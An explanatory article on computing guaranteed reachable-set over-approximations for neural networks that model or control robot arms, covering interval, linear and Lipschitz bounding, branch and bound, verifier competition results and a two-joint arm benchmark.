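# Guaranteed reachable-set estimates for learned controllers and kinematic models of robot arms, and their use in safe planning

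## Reachable sets, robot arms and learned models

The reachable set of a system is the set of all outputs it can produce from inputs within given limits. Engineers compute such sets to check safety. If the joint sensors of a robot arm are accurate only to within a degree, the hand could be at any of infinitely many positions, and a plan for moving it past an obstacle has to be safe for all of them. The technique grew out of model checking, a 1980s method for proving automatically that a system with discrete states, such as a computer chip, meets its requirements. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) recounts how researchers extended it to continuous systems in the 1990s. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural networks, which can help model or steer an arm.

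### A two-joint arm

The simplest useful example is an arm that moves in a plane. It has two rigid links, of lengths l1 and l2, and two rotating joints. The shoulder angle θ1 sets the direction of the first link, and the elbow angle θ2 sets how far the second link turns away from the first. The hand or tool at the far end is the end effector. Its position (x, y) follows from trigonometry, and Dartmouth's *Robot modelling*, a set of course notes, gives it as:

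x = l1 cos θ1 + l2 cos(θ1 + θ2)

y = l1 sin θ1 + l2 sin(θ1 + θ2)

This function from joint angles to position is the arm's forward kinematics. Kinematics covers only positions, not forces and torques, which belong to dynamics. Rigid arms with more joints have longer formulas of the same kind, which software evaluates in microseconds, according to *Robot Kinematics*, a University of Illinois textbook chapter.

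Suppose the links measure 0.6 m and 0.4 m, and the sensors read θ1 = 0° and θ2 = 90°, each with an error of up to ±1°. The formula puts the hand at (0.6, 0.4). An elbow error alone moves the hand sideways by up to 7 mm, while a shoulder error swings the whole arm and moves the hand both sideways and up or down. Together, the errors give a slanted region of possible hand positions, nearly a parallelogram, that spans about 28 mm in x and 21 mm in y. This region depends strongly on the arm's posture. When the arm is straight (θ2 = 0°), the same errors produce a sliver about 49 mm long and less than half a millimetre wide.

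### What a neural network is, and what it does in an arm

A neural network is a function built from many copies of one small unit, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results and a further constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve f, the activation function:

output = f(w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b)

Common choices for f are the S-shaped hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The activation function lets a large enough network approximate practically any function; without it, the layers would reduce to a single linear map. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to those in a set of examples. The weights and biases then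 stay fixed, so an engineer who wants to bound the outputs has the complete function to work with, even if it is hard to interpret.

In a robot arm, a network can serve as a kinematic model, which uses joint angles or motor commands to predict where the hand or the links will be. It can also serve as a controller, which uses measurements to choose the next action. *Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025), a survey, defines such a controller, or policy, as a function from an observation and a goal to an action. It explains that engineers train policies instead of programming them because objects, contacts and task variations combine in too many ways to cover with hand-written rules.

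The remaining job is to model dynamics, or predict how the arm and the objects around it will respond to an action. In *A review of learning-based dynamics models for robotic manipulation*, Ai, Tian and colleagues (2025) note that models based on physical principles often generalize well but usually need complete information about the state of the scene, which cameras may not provide. Learned models work directly from the perceived data. They now include video generators that take a robot's actions as input, predictors of three-dimensional scenes, and predictive components of systems that combine vision, language and action (*World Models for Robotic Manipulation*, 2026).

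The tools that compute guaranteed sets cannot handle most of these newer networks. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that many current tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks with simple activation functions, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, the large designs behind language models and image generators.

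### Why learn kinematics that geometry already supplies?

There is often little reason to learn a model of a well-made rigid arm. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, point out that manufacturers build conventional robots to be easy to model, using stiff materials, precisely machined parts, joints with little play and an accurate sensor in every joint. Soft robots lack these features. Their bodies deform a great deal, respond with a delay and weaken with use, and the equations that describe such materials are slow to solve.

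Li and colleagues therefore trained a network on two to three hours of video from twelve depth cameras, recorded while a robot carried out random commands. The network learned how each point on the robot moves when a command changes. One of their test machines was a hand-assembled arm with 3D-printed parts, cheap motors, a lot of play in its gears and no sensors. With a single camera for feedback, their method moved the arm's end effector to target positions with an average error under 6 mm. This error is large by industrial standards, but the method did not require a hand-written model of the arm.

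Other researchers have learned models of soft robots for similar reasons. *SOFTMAP* (Ma, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) models soft fingers that are moved by tendons. These fingers vary from copy to copy, and their shape depends partly on their earlier movements. A small network trained in simulation predicts the finger's shape from motor commands, and a second network corrects the predicted shape using a few real observations. *Correspondence-Free, Function-Based Sim-to-Real Learning for Deformable Surface Control* (2025) replaces a numerical simulation of the robot's deformation with a network to increase speed.

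Other learning methods can model a soft robot's kinematics better than a neural network. In *Data-driven Kinematic Modeling in Soft Robots*, Jiang, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on two simulated soft robots and one real soft finger. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, performed best overall, and the neural network ranked in the middle. On the simulated finger, the network's typical error nearly tripled when the commands were outside the range of the training data.

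For rigid industrial arms, the choice between a learned model and a formula is closer. The arms' links bend under load and their motors have backlash, so the manufacturer's geometry is slightly wrong, by an amount that changes with posture. Lu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Configuration-Dependent Robot Kinematics Model and Calibration*, measured two Yaskawa arms in 1,500 poses each. The manufacturer's parameters misplaced the tool by up to 1.72 mm on one arm and 3.07 mm on the other. A network with 87,633 coefficients, which adjusts those parameters according to the shoulder and elbow angles, cut the worst errors to 0.78 and 0.77 mm. A formula with 312 coefficients, made of a few sines and cosines, reached 0.74 and 0.99 mm. The team chose that form because gravity loads the joints in the same pattern.

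A more detailed physical model can also reduce error. In *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics*, Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues (2026) added terms for bending, heat and gear errors to the geometric model of a KUKA industrial arm. This gave a mean position error of 26.8 micrometres, compared with 102.3 for geometry alone. So the case for learned kinematics is good for soft or cheap arms and rather weak for stiff, well-measured ones. The two-joint arm above doesn't need a network, but researchers train one on it because it is a small, convenient test problem.

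### Input sets, reachable sets and bounds

Let F stand for the function under study, whether a kinematic formula or a trained network. The input set X contains every input F might receive, given bounded error in the sensors or in the estimated state. It is usually a box: here, θ1 between −1° and 1° and θ2 between 89° and 91°. The reachable set is then

Y = { F(x) : x in X }

which in the example is the slanted region of hand positions.

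The exact Y is rarely available for a network. Proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Engineers therefore use an over-approximation, a set that provably contains all of Y. *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017), an early work on the subject, calls this set an output reachable set estimation. The definition requires only containment, so even the entire plane qualifies, although it is too large to be useful.

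Conservatism is the amount by which an over-approximation exceeds the true reachable set. In the arm example, the smallest upright rectangle around the slanted region measures 28 by 21 mm, and the hand cannot reach about half of its area. A method that only estimates the edges will produce a larger rectangle. The excess can be measured by area, as here, or by the Hausdorff distance, which Xiang and colleagues use. For an over-approximation, this is the greatest distance from any of its points to the nearest point of the true set. For the rectangle it is about 12 mm, at two opposite corners.

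A sampled estimate errs in the other direction, because it can miss reachable outputs. An engineer draws inputs at random from X, runs F on each and plots the outputs. Every plotted point is reachable, but the gaps between the points and the strip beyond the outermost ones remain unexplored. Althoff and colleagues describe simulation as useful for finding faults but unable to give a formal guarantee, since nobody can simulate every case. Xiang and colleagues found no unsafe output in 5,000 random runs of a network trained on a two-joint arm, but they likewise declined to call the network safe on that basis.

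The definition also covers systems that run over time. The inputs are then the possible starting states and any disturbances along the way, and the reachable set at time t contains every state the system could be in at that moment. This version applies to a closed loop, in which the controller's output drives the machine and the machine's state feeds back to the controller at each step.

Robotics textbooks also use "reachable" in a different sense. The reachable workspace of an arm is the region its end effector can touch in any permitted posture, with no obstacles present. For the two-joint arm, turning the elbow through a full circle while the shoulder stays still moves the hand around a circle of radius l2. Turning the shoulder then sweeps that circle around the base, producing a ring with outer radius l1 + l2 and inner radius equal to the difference between the link lengths. In the example,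 these radii are 1 m and 0.2 m. Designers use the workspace to decide where to mount the arm. The workspace is the reachable set for the largest possible input set, which contains every permitted combination of joint angles. It covers about three square metres in the example, compared with about three square centimetres for the reachable set for one-degree errors.

### The safety test and its three answers

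Let U be the unsafe region, for instance the space an obstacle fills. The arm is safe if Y and U have no point in common. Y is unknown, but its over-approximation is known and contains every point of Y. So if the over-approximation shares no point with U, neither does Y. Xiang and colleagues state this as a lemma.

The lemma applies only to F. If F is a formula or a network whose prediction of the real hand's position is off by 3 mm, the proof is still correct, but it does not remove that error. Althoff and colleagues say the model must capture all behaviours of the real system for the results to hold in reality.

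The test has three possible answers because the converse of the lemma fails. Xiang and colleagues cut the input set into cells and first run the network at the centre of each one. If an input that belongs to X gives an output in U, the answer is "unsafe", with that input as evidence. Otherwise, they compute an over-approximation. If it does not intersect U, the answer is "safe"; if it does, the answer is "uncertain". "Safe" and "unsafe" are both reliable answers. "Uncertain" can mean either that some untried input leads to an unsafe output or that the bound is too loose.

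Suppose the tip of a bolt is 12 mm to the right of the arm's nominal hand position and 9 mm above it. The bolt lies inside the 28 by 21 mm rectangle, so the test cannot return "safe", even though the hand cannot touch the bolt. To raise the hand 9 mm, the shoulder must turn upward by almost the full degree allowed, which also moves the hand to the left. The test can account for this by splitting the range of shoulder errors at zero and computing a rectangle for each half. The rectangle for upward errors ends 7 mm to the right of the nominal position, and the one for downward errors barely rises above that position. Neither contains the bolt, so the test now returns "safe".

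Xiang and colleagues show the same thing on a small network with two inputs and random weights. Their method returned "uncertain" with 15 cells and "safe" with 60 cells of half the width. A cautious planner, which must treat "uncertain" as "unsafe", would have rejected that network on the coarser grid. The computation needed for refinement depends on the number of inputs, because halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by four for an arm with two joints and by 64 for an arm with six.

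## What theorems guarantee about a network's output

The number of cells a safety test needs depends on how tightly it can bound the network's outputs from each cell. Four bounding methods cover most of the ideas in use. Each is proven to compute a set containing every output the network can produce from the cell. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers only approximate.

### Maximum sensitivity: one radius per layer

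Xiang and colleagues' 2017 method is based on a quantity they call maximum sensitivity. The maximum sensitivity at an input x is the largest amount by which any component of the output can change when each component of x changes by up to δ.

For a single layer the calculation is exact. Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, the sum that goes into its activation function f. If every input can move by up to δ, the pre-activation can lie anywhere between

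z − δ(|w1| + … + |wn|) and z + δ(|w1| + … + |wn|)

The method requires an activation function that never decreases, such as tanh or ReLU. A neuron's extreme outputs then occur at the two ends of this range, and its deviation is the larger of their distances from f(z). The largest deviation in a layer is that layer's radius, which serves as δ for the next layer. The last layer's radius defines a box centred on F(x).

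The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer's true inputs are within δ of the centre because δ is half the width of the cell. If a layer's true inputs are within δ of the centre, its true outputs are within the new radius, so the assumption also holds for the next layer. If the cells cover the input set, the union of their output boxes covers the reachable set.

Xiang and colleagues call the final number the maximum sensitivity of the whole network, but for networks with more than one layer it is an upper limit on the maximum, because the worst cases of different layers may never occur together. The containment proof still holds because it requires only an upper limit.

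### Interval bound propagation: two limits per neuron

A single radius per layer wastes a lot of information. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, used interval bound propagation instead, which keeps a separate lower and upper limit for every neuron. The sign of each weight determines which input limit to use:

lower limit of z = b + the sum of all terms wj × (lower limit of xj if wj ≥ 0, upper limit of xj if wj < 0)

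The upper limit of z uses the opposite choices. Since f never decreases, applying it to both limits of z gives the limits of the neuron's output, which are the input limits for the next layer. The result is sound because no allowed combination of inputs can push the sum outside its limits.

In their 2017 paper, Xiang and colleagues print the weights of the two-input random network on which they tried their safety test. It has five tanh neurons and two outputs. The first neuron has weights −0.9507 and −0.7680 and bias 1.1836, and both inputs range from 0 to 1. Both weights are negative, so the pre-activation is lowest when both inputs are 1:

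1.1836 − 0.9507 − 0.7680 = −0.535

It is highest, at 1.184, when both inputs are 0. Applying tanh gives an output between −0.489 and 0.829. These limits are exact for this neuron because its output reaches both.

Maximum sensitivity does worse on the same neuron. The neuron's output is 0.313 at the centre of the input box and can rise by 0.515 or fall by 0.803, but the method uses the larger number as the radius in both directions. It therefore allows outputs up to 1.116, although tanh never exceeds 1. It also applies this radius to the other four neurons, one of which can move by only 0.254.

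Interval propagation has a weakness of its own, which a very small network shows best. Let two neurons both copy an input x between 0 and 1, and let the output be their difference:

u1 = x, u2 = x, y = u1 − u2

The output y is always 0, but interval propagation returns [−1, 1]. It keeps only the range of each neuron, which is [0, 1] for both u1 and u2, so it has to allow for u1 = 0 while u2 = 1. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, illustrate the same looseness on a two-layer network whose activations are all linear, where the excess comes entirely from treating related neurons as independent.

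### Linear bound propagation: lines traced back to the input

Linear bound propagation tracks how the neurons depend on the input. The best-known version is CROWN, which *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced for ReLU, tanh and two other activation functions. CROWN encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines, fitted to the range of the neuron's pre-activation.

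For a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation z lies between l and u, there are three cases. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. If l ≥ 0, the output is always z. In both cases the lines coincide with the function and nothing is lost. If the range includes zero in its interior, the lines are

upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l)

lower line: αz, for any α from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent graph. The lower line passes through the bend with a free slope α, which a program can adjust to make the final bound as tight as possible. For a smooth curve such as tanh, the lines are tangents or chords, depending on which way the curve bends within the range.

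The algorithm then works backwards from the output. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain the steps in a tutorial for control engineers. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, and the goal is a lower bound:

1. Replace each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. Every replacement can only reduce the total.
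2. The result is linear in the pre-activations of that layer. Since these are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, substitute those sums.
3. Repeat for each earlier layer until only the network's inputs remain.

This produces a guarantee of the form F(x) ≥ a·x + d for every x in the box. The right-hand side is smallest at the corner where each input with a positive coefficient is at its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its upper limit. Exchanging the lines gives an upper bound in the same way. Fitting the lines requires knowing the range of every pre-activation in advance, and the tightest simple way to find these ranges is to run the same procedure for each earlier neuron first. A single backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

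In the copying example, both neurons have pre-activation x, which is never negative, so both lines are x. Substitution gives y = x − x = 0, the exact answer.

The bounds are looser if the two neurons are ReLUs and x ranges from −1 to 1. The true difference is still 0, but both neurons now bend within the range, so each is bounded above by the line (x + 1)/2 and, with α = 1/2, below by the line x/2. The difference is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2 and at least −1/2. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range [−1, 1].

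Li and colleagues describe linear bounds as much tighter than interval bounds. This is usually true, but a poorly chosen line can make the linear bound looser. For example, if the input z to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 1, the lower bound αz with α = 1 falls to −1, while interval bounds give the correct minimum of 0.

### Lipschitz bounds: one limit on steepness

A Lipschitz constant L limits how steep a function can be. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their outputs differ by at most L × d. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) uses this to bound a network's output without following ranges through its layers.

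They bound one number J at a time, such as the network's predicted height for a robot's hand. No point in a box-shaped cell is farther from the centre than half the cell's diameter, which is the distance between opposite corners. So for every x in the cell,

J(x) ≥ J(centre) − (L/2) × diameter

Applying the formula in four directions (left, right, up and down) gives a rectangle. Adding more directions gives a polygon, which can fit a slanted region more closely.

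The bound is valid only if L is a proven upper limit on the function's steepness. An estimate from sampled pairs of inputs could miss the steepest place, and the bound would then not be guaranteed. Entesari and colleagues compute L with LipSDP, which solves a convex optimization problem over matrices. This takes some time, but the same L applies to the whole input set, so each cell then needs only one evaluation of the network. The drawback is that flat parts of the function get the same safety margin as the steepest part.

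### The four methods on one network

The printed five-neuron network is small enough to work through in full. The table gives the width of each method's range for the two outputs, with the full input box as a single cell. The linear bounds use tangent points chosen to suit each side of the output box. The Lipschitz constant is the simplest valid one, a product of the norms of the weight matrices.

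| Method | Width, first output | Width, second output |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sensitivity | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Lipschitz bound | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Interval bound propagation | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Linear bound propagation | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| True range | 1.9 | 2.5 |

LipSDP would give a smaller L and a narrower Lipschitz range. But the first output has a slope of about 2.2 at one corner of the input box, so any valid L would give that output a range at least about 3.1 wide. On this network, linear bounds come close to the true range without partitioning, while maximum sensitivity overstates the first output's range almost fourfold. The methods may rank differently on other networks.

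### Why smaller cells give tighter bounds

The 2020 paper by Xiang and colleagues includes a theorem on the looseness of interval propagation. It defines the excess width as the width of the computed box minus the width of the true output range, where the width of a box is its longest side. For a network with m layers,

excess width ≤ γ × width of the input box, where γ = ξ^m × ‖W1‖ × … × ‖Wm‖

Here ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for both tanh and ReLU, and ‖W‖ measures the size of a layer's weights. For boxes, the suitable measure is the largest sum of absolute weights for any neuron in the layer.

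In the copying example with x between 0 and 1, the first layer has size 1 and the second has size 2, so γ = 2. The theorem bounds the excess by 2, and the actual excess of [−1, 1] over the single value 0 is exactly 2. Dividing the input into k equal cells gives both neurons a range of width 1/k in each cell, so interval propagation returns [−1/k, 1/k] for every cell. The union of these results is the same interval, so the excess is 2/k, or 0.02 with 100 cells.

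The limit is usually looser than this. For the five-neuron network, γ is about 7.7, while the excess width in the table is about 1.8. The gap arises because the proof bounds the width of the entire computed box by γ times the input width. The excess cannot be larger than the entire width, so the theorem follows, but the proof does not subtract the part of the box that the network's outputs fill.

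The same proof shows why partitioning works. A narrow cell has a narrow computed box that contains at least one true output, so every point in the box is close to a true output. The union of the boxes therefore exceeds the reachable set by a Hausdorff distance of at most γ times the cell width. Because γ is fixed for a given network, only smaller cells can improve this guarantee.

Linear bounds gain even more from partitioning. The gap between a smooth curve and its chord shrinks roughly with the square of the interval's length, so halving the interval leaves about a quarter of the gap. With ReLU neurons, the gap can vanish. In the example with x between −1 and 1, a cut at zero leaves one cell in which both neurons output 0 and another in which both output x. Linear bounds are then exact in both cells, while interval bounds still give [−1, 1] in the second.

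Everett and colleagues measured the combined effect on larger networks, defining error as the computed region's excess area divided by the true area. On a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the error without partitioning was 9.06 for intervals and 1.55 for CROWN. Partitioning with the same splitting rule and a budget of 100 bound computations reduced these errors to 1.49 and 0.11. On a network with several such layers, the same partitioning reduced the interval error only from about 107,000 to 21,000, but reduced CROWN's from 574 to 0.19. The theorem partly explains the interval results, because γ is a product with one factor for each layer. Partitioning can make up for loose bounds in a shallow network, but a deep one may require an impractical number of cells.

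### Convergence of branch and bound

Cutting every cell to the same small size is wasteful, because many cells have no effect on the final answer. Branch and bound, a standard optimization technique, refines only the cells that might affect the answer. To find the smallest value of J over the input set, ReachLipBnB computes two bounds for each cell. The Lipschitz formula gives a lower bound on J in the cell, and the value of J at the cell's centre gives an upper bound on the minimum over the input set, since the network produces that output.

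The algorithm splits some of the cells, by rules that vary between methods, and computes both numbers for the new ones. It discards any cell whose lower bound is higher than a value already found elsewhere, because the minimum cannot be in that cell. It stops when the lowest remaining lower bound is within a chosen tolerance ε of the lowest value found.

Entesari and colleagues prove that it always gets there. The two numbers for a cell differ by (L/2) × diameter, so the difference is at most ε as soon as

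diameter ≤ 2ε/L

Since repeated splitting along the longest side makes every remaining cell this small eventually, the algorithm can reach any tolerance above zero.

The proof does not guarantee that this will be quick. Suppose each input ranges from 0 to 1, L is 5 and ε is 0.01. Covering the input set with small enough cells takes about 125,000 cells with two inputs and about 5 × 10^16 with six. Discarding cells early reduces these numbers, often greatly, but they still depend on the number of inputs.

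A safety test can stop sooner than a search for the exact minimum. If J is the predicted distance between a hand and an obstacle, less the required clearance, the plan is safe once every cell has a lower bound of at least zero. If the true minimum of J is 0.05, cells are small enough when their lower bounds are within 0.05 of the true minimum in each cell. If a safe plan only just meets the requirement, as in a tight space, the cells near the closest point must be much smaller, and the test may run out of time.

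Better bounds on small cells reduce the work. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, treat the Lipschitz bound as the simplest in a series. For all inputs within a distance r of a centre c, it limits the output f to

f(c) + L·r

The next bound uses the slope at the centre, g, instead of the steepest slope anywhere. It adds a term for how fast the slope can change, with L1 as the limit on that rate:

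f(c) + g·r + (1/2)·L1·r²

The second bound is tighter than the first whenever r ≤ 2(L − g)/L1, so it helps most where the function is much flatter at the centre than at its steepest point. A third bound replaces L1 with the curvature at the centre and adds a term in r³ for changes in curvature. It is tighter than the second when r is small enough. The HITAB program computes all three bounds and keeps the tightest. The formulas require smooth second derivatives, so they apply to tanh networks but not to ReLU networks.

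The test case was a tanh controller for a simulated drone with six state variables, over ten time steps. With a tolerance of 0.01, HITAB needed 119,700 branches and 109 seconds, compared with 908,000 branches and 320 seconds for an earlier method that used only slopes. With a tolerance of 0.001, HITAB needed almost three quarters fewer branches than the earlier method, but the time only fell from 555 to 531 seconds, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Each of the tighter bounds takes longer to compute, which can cancel the benefit of needing fewer of them.

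### Why exact sets are rarely computed

Xiang and colleagues cite the 2017 paper on the solver Reluplex for the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem therefore belongs to a large family of equally hard search problems.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows where the difficulty comes from. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned logic puzzles called 3-SAT formulas into networks. Each formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all the clauses at once.

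A ReLU network with a single hidden layer can represent such a formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only if p and q are 0 and r is 1, and the neuron ReLU(r − p − q) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for the other seven assignments. One such neuron per clause is enough to detect any failure. The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. Two more neurons per variable rule these out, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between.

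This network can produce an output in a certain region exactly when the formula has a solution, so a program that could always compute exact reachable sets quickly could also solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

The result concerns exact answers in the worst case. Some over-approximation is easy to compute, because a pass of interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network twice. The construction also needs one input for each logical variable, up to 100 in the benchmark, so it does not show that the problem is hard for networks with two inputs. For a model of a two-joint arm, cutting the input box into thousands of cells is often feasible.

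### General-purpose verifiers in 2026

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. According to the tutorial by Li and colleagues, it normally works in three stages. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients towards a violation. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole input set. If those are too loose, it splits the input set and bounds the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

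The program accepts any formula built from a long list of operations, including multiplication, sine, cosine and the usual network layers. An arm's kinematic formula qualifies, and so does the difference between that formula and a network trained to imitate it. An engineer could therefore bound the network's error relative to the formula over a whole range of joint angles. The bound would not include the formula's error relative to the physical arm.

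VNN-COMP, an annual competition, compares neural network verifiers on equal-cost hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the verifier must prove the property or find an input that violates it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 16 main and nine additional benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 24 main and six additional benchmarks, and 13 tools took part.

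In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A new tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The results also give some idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, proved 544 properties without it, using the same library of linear bounds as α,β-CROWN, with adjustable slopes. The comparison is imperfect because α,β-CROWN also ran on a graphics processor and has other ways to tighten its bounds. Still, linear bounds alone evidently leave many true properties unproved.

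The benchmark networks range from aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A small kinematic model is well within this range, but factors other than size can also make verification difficult. For one of the benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 questions about six image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. It failed to settle 5% of the questions overall and 14% for the worst network, even though developers had trained all six to be robust.

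A theorem also does not rule out mistakes in the software that applies it. In 2026 the organizers recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the thirteen tools. The counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early prototype whose developer partly blames a late bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. The counts do not show how many of these results were false proofs of safety, which would matter most for a robot. False proofs are also hard to detect, because for most questions nobody knows the right answer unless some tool finds a valid counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains violations that its designers made hard to find. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to supply a proof for every property they report as verified, so that users would not have to trust the verifier.

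## Benchmark computations on a two-joint arm

A theorem can guarantee that an estimate contains the whole reachable set, but researchers have to run the methods on test problems to see how much larger than the set the estimates are. Since 2017, several groups have used the same small problem, a neural network trained to imitate the forward kinematics of a two-joint arm.

### Measuring how loose an estimate is

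Researchers measure looseness by excess width, by Hausdorff distance or, as Everett and colleagues do, by extra area:

extra area = (A_estimate − A_true) / A_true

These measures can rank two estimates in opposite orders. Suppose a hand can reach exactly the points in a square with 100 mm sides. One method returns the square with a 1 mm border. Another returns the square with a spike, 20 mm long and 2 mm wide, on its right side.

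| Estimate | Extra area | Excess width | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with border | 4.0% | 2 mm | 1.4 mm |
| Square with spike | 0.4% | 20 mm | 20 mm |

The estimate with the spike is ten times better by area. But if an obstacle stands 10 mm to the right of the square, in line with the spike, the safety test returns "uncertain" for this estimate and "safe" for the one with the border. The spike does not affect the test result if the obstacle is on the left.

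The right measure therefore depends on the use. Everett and colleagues consider three targets. An upright box is enough if the safe region is also a box. A convex hull, the shape of a rubber band stretched around the set, fits slanted sides and outward curves more closely than a box does. A single lower bound is enough if only one number matters, such as the hand's height above a table.

For an arm, the measured error of a reachable-set estimate depends heavily on the set it is compared with. If the links are 0.6 m and 0.4 m long and both joints range from 60° to 120°, the hand covers a curved region of 0.251 m² by the exact formula. The region's convex hull has an area of 0.291 m², 16% more than the region, and its smallest upright box has an area of 0.559 m², 122% more. Even a perfect box would score poorly against the region itself, so it makes more sense to compare a box estimate with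 the smallest box and a hull estimate with the true hull.

Researchers usually approximate a network's true output area by running the network on many inputs. Everett and colleagues sampled the input set exhaustively, and *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) used a grid of 1,000 points. The hull of the sampled outputs lies inside the true hull, so A_true comes out too small and the error too large. For example, the hull of 1,000 random points in a square misses about 1.8% of the square on average, so a perfect estimate would appear almost 2% too large.

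The area that sampling misses hardly matters for loose estimates, but it can hide the differences between tight ones. If sampling misses 1% of the area, true errors of 1% and 0.1% are measured as 2.0% and 1.1%, so a tenfold reduction in error looks like roughly a twofold one. Comparing the areas of two guaranteed estimates with each other, as the 2023 paper also does, avoids this problem because it does not require the true area.

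### A safe box for the hand

Xiang and colleagues introduced the arm problem in a 2017 paper. Their 2-5-2 network takes the two joint angles as inputs, passes them through five tanh neurons and returns the x and y position of the hand. The training examples came from the arm's normal working zone, where both angles are between 75° and 105° (5π/12 and 7π/12 radians). The arm may occasionally enter a buffer zone that extends to 60° and 120° (π/3 and 2π/3), but may go no further.

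The safety test covers both zones. The working zone makes up a quarter of the joint-angle combinations tested, so the network has to extrapolate from its training data for the other three quarters. For every combination, the predicted hand position must satisfy −14 ≤ x ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ y ≤ 17, in the model's units of length.

Xiang and colleagues divided the range of joint angles into square cells and used maximum sensitivity to bound the network's output on each one. They first used cells with a radius (half-width) of 0.05 radians, or 5.7° wide, with 11 per joint and 121 in all. The estimate extended outside the safe box, so the test returned "uncertain". The 5,000 random runs mentioned earlier then produced no unsafe output. When the radius was reduced to 0.02 radians, with 27 cells per joint and 729 in all, the whole estimate fitted inside the safe box, which proved the network safe.

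The random runs give some evidence about how common unsafe inputs are. If unsafe inputs made up 0.06% of the input set, 5,000 uniform random runs would miss them all only about 5% of the time. But 0.06% of this input set is a patch about 1.5° by 1.5°, and sampling does not limit how steep the network is within such a patch, which determines how far the predicted hand position can move there.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, analyse this gap in general. Many sampling methods guarantee, with high confidence, that the outputs missed by the estimate have at most a small total probability. Those outputs can still lie far from all the others, for instance at the end of a thin spike, which makes the Hausdorff distance large. Liu and colleagues show that a probability guarantee implies a distance guarantee if three conditions hold: the input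 set has no thin points or slivers, the sampling covers all of it with some minimum density, and the system's steepness has a known limit. Lipschitz bounds also require the last condition.

The 2017 proof closes the gap by covering every input, though only for the network and not for a physical arm.

### Letting simulations choose the cells

In their 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues used random runs to avoid splitting cells that cannot affect the size of the estimated box:

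1. Run the network on random inputs (1,000 for the arm) and draw the smallest upright box around the outputs. This is the simulated box.
2. Bound the network's outputs on the whole input set by interval propagation.
3. If a cell's output bound lies inside the simulated box, leave the cell alone. Splitting it cannot shrink the final box, since the network really does produce outputs at the simulated box's edges.
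4. Otherwise, cut the cell in half, bound both halves and repeat, until the cells are narrower than a chosen tolerance.

The random runs affect only the choice of cells. Every cell still has a proven bound, so the answer is correct even if an unlucky sample slows the program.

On the arm network, with a tolerance of 0.01 radians, this simulation-guided method ended with 397 cells and took 0.14 seconds, while a uniform grid had 16,384 cells and took 4.43 seconds. Both gave the same output box, with x from −12.03 to 1.12 and y from 2.84 to 14.89. The boxes should match if both runs used the same bounds, because the guided method cuts the cells that determine the box's edges to the size of the grid's cells.

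The count of 397 slightly understates the work. Each split replaces one cell with two, so the program had to bound 793 cells in total, which is still only about 5% of 16,384. It also ran the network 1,000 times.

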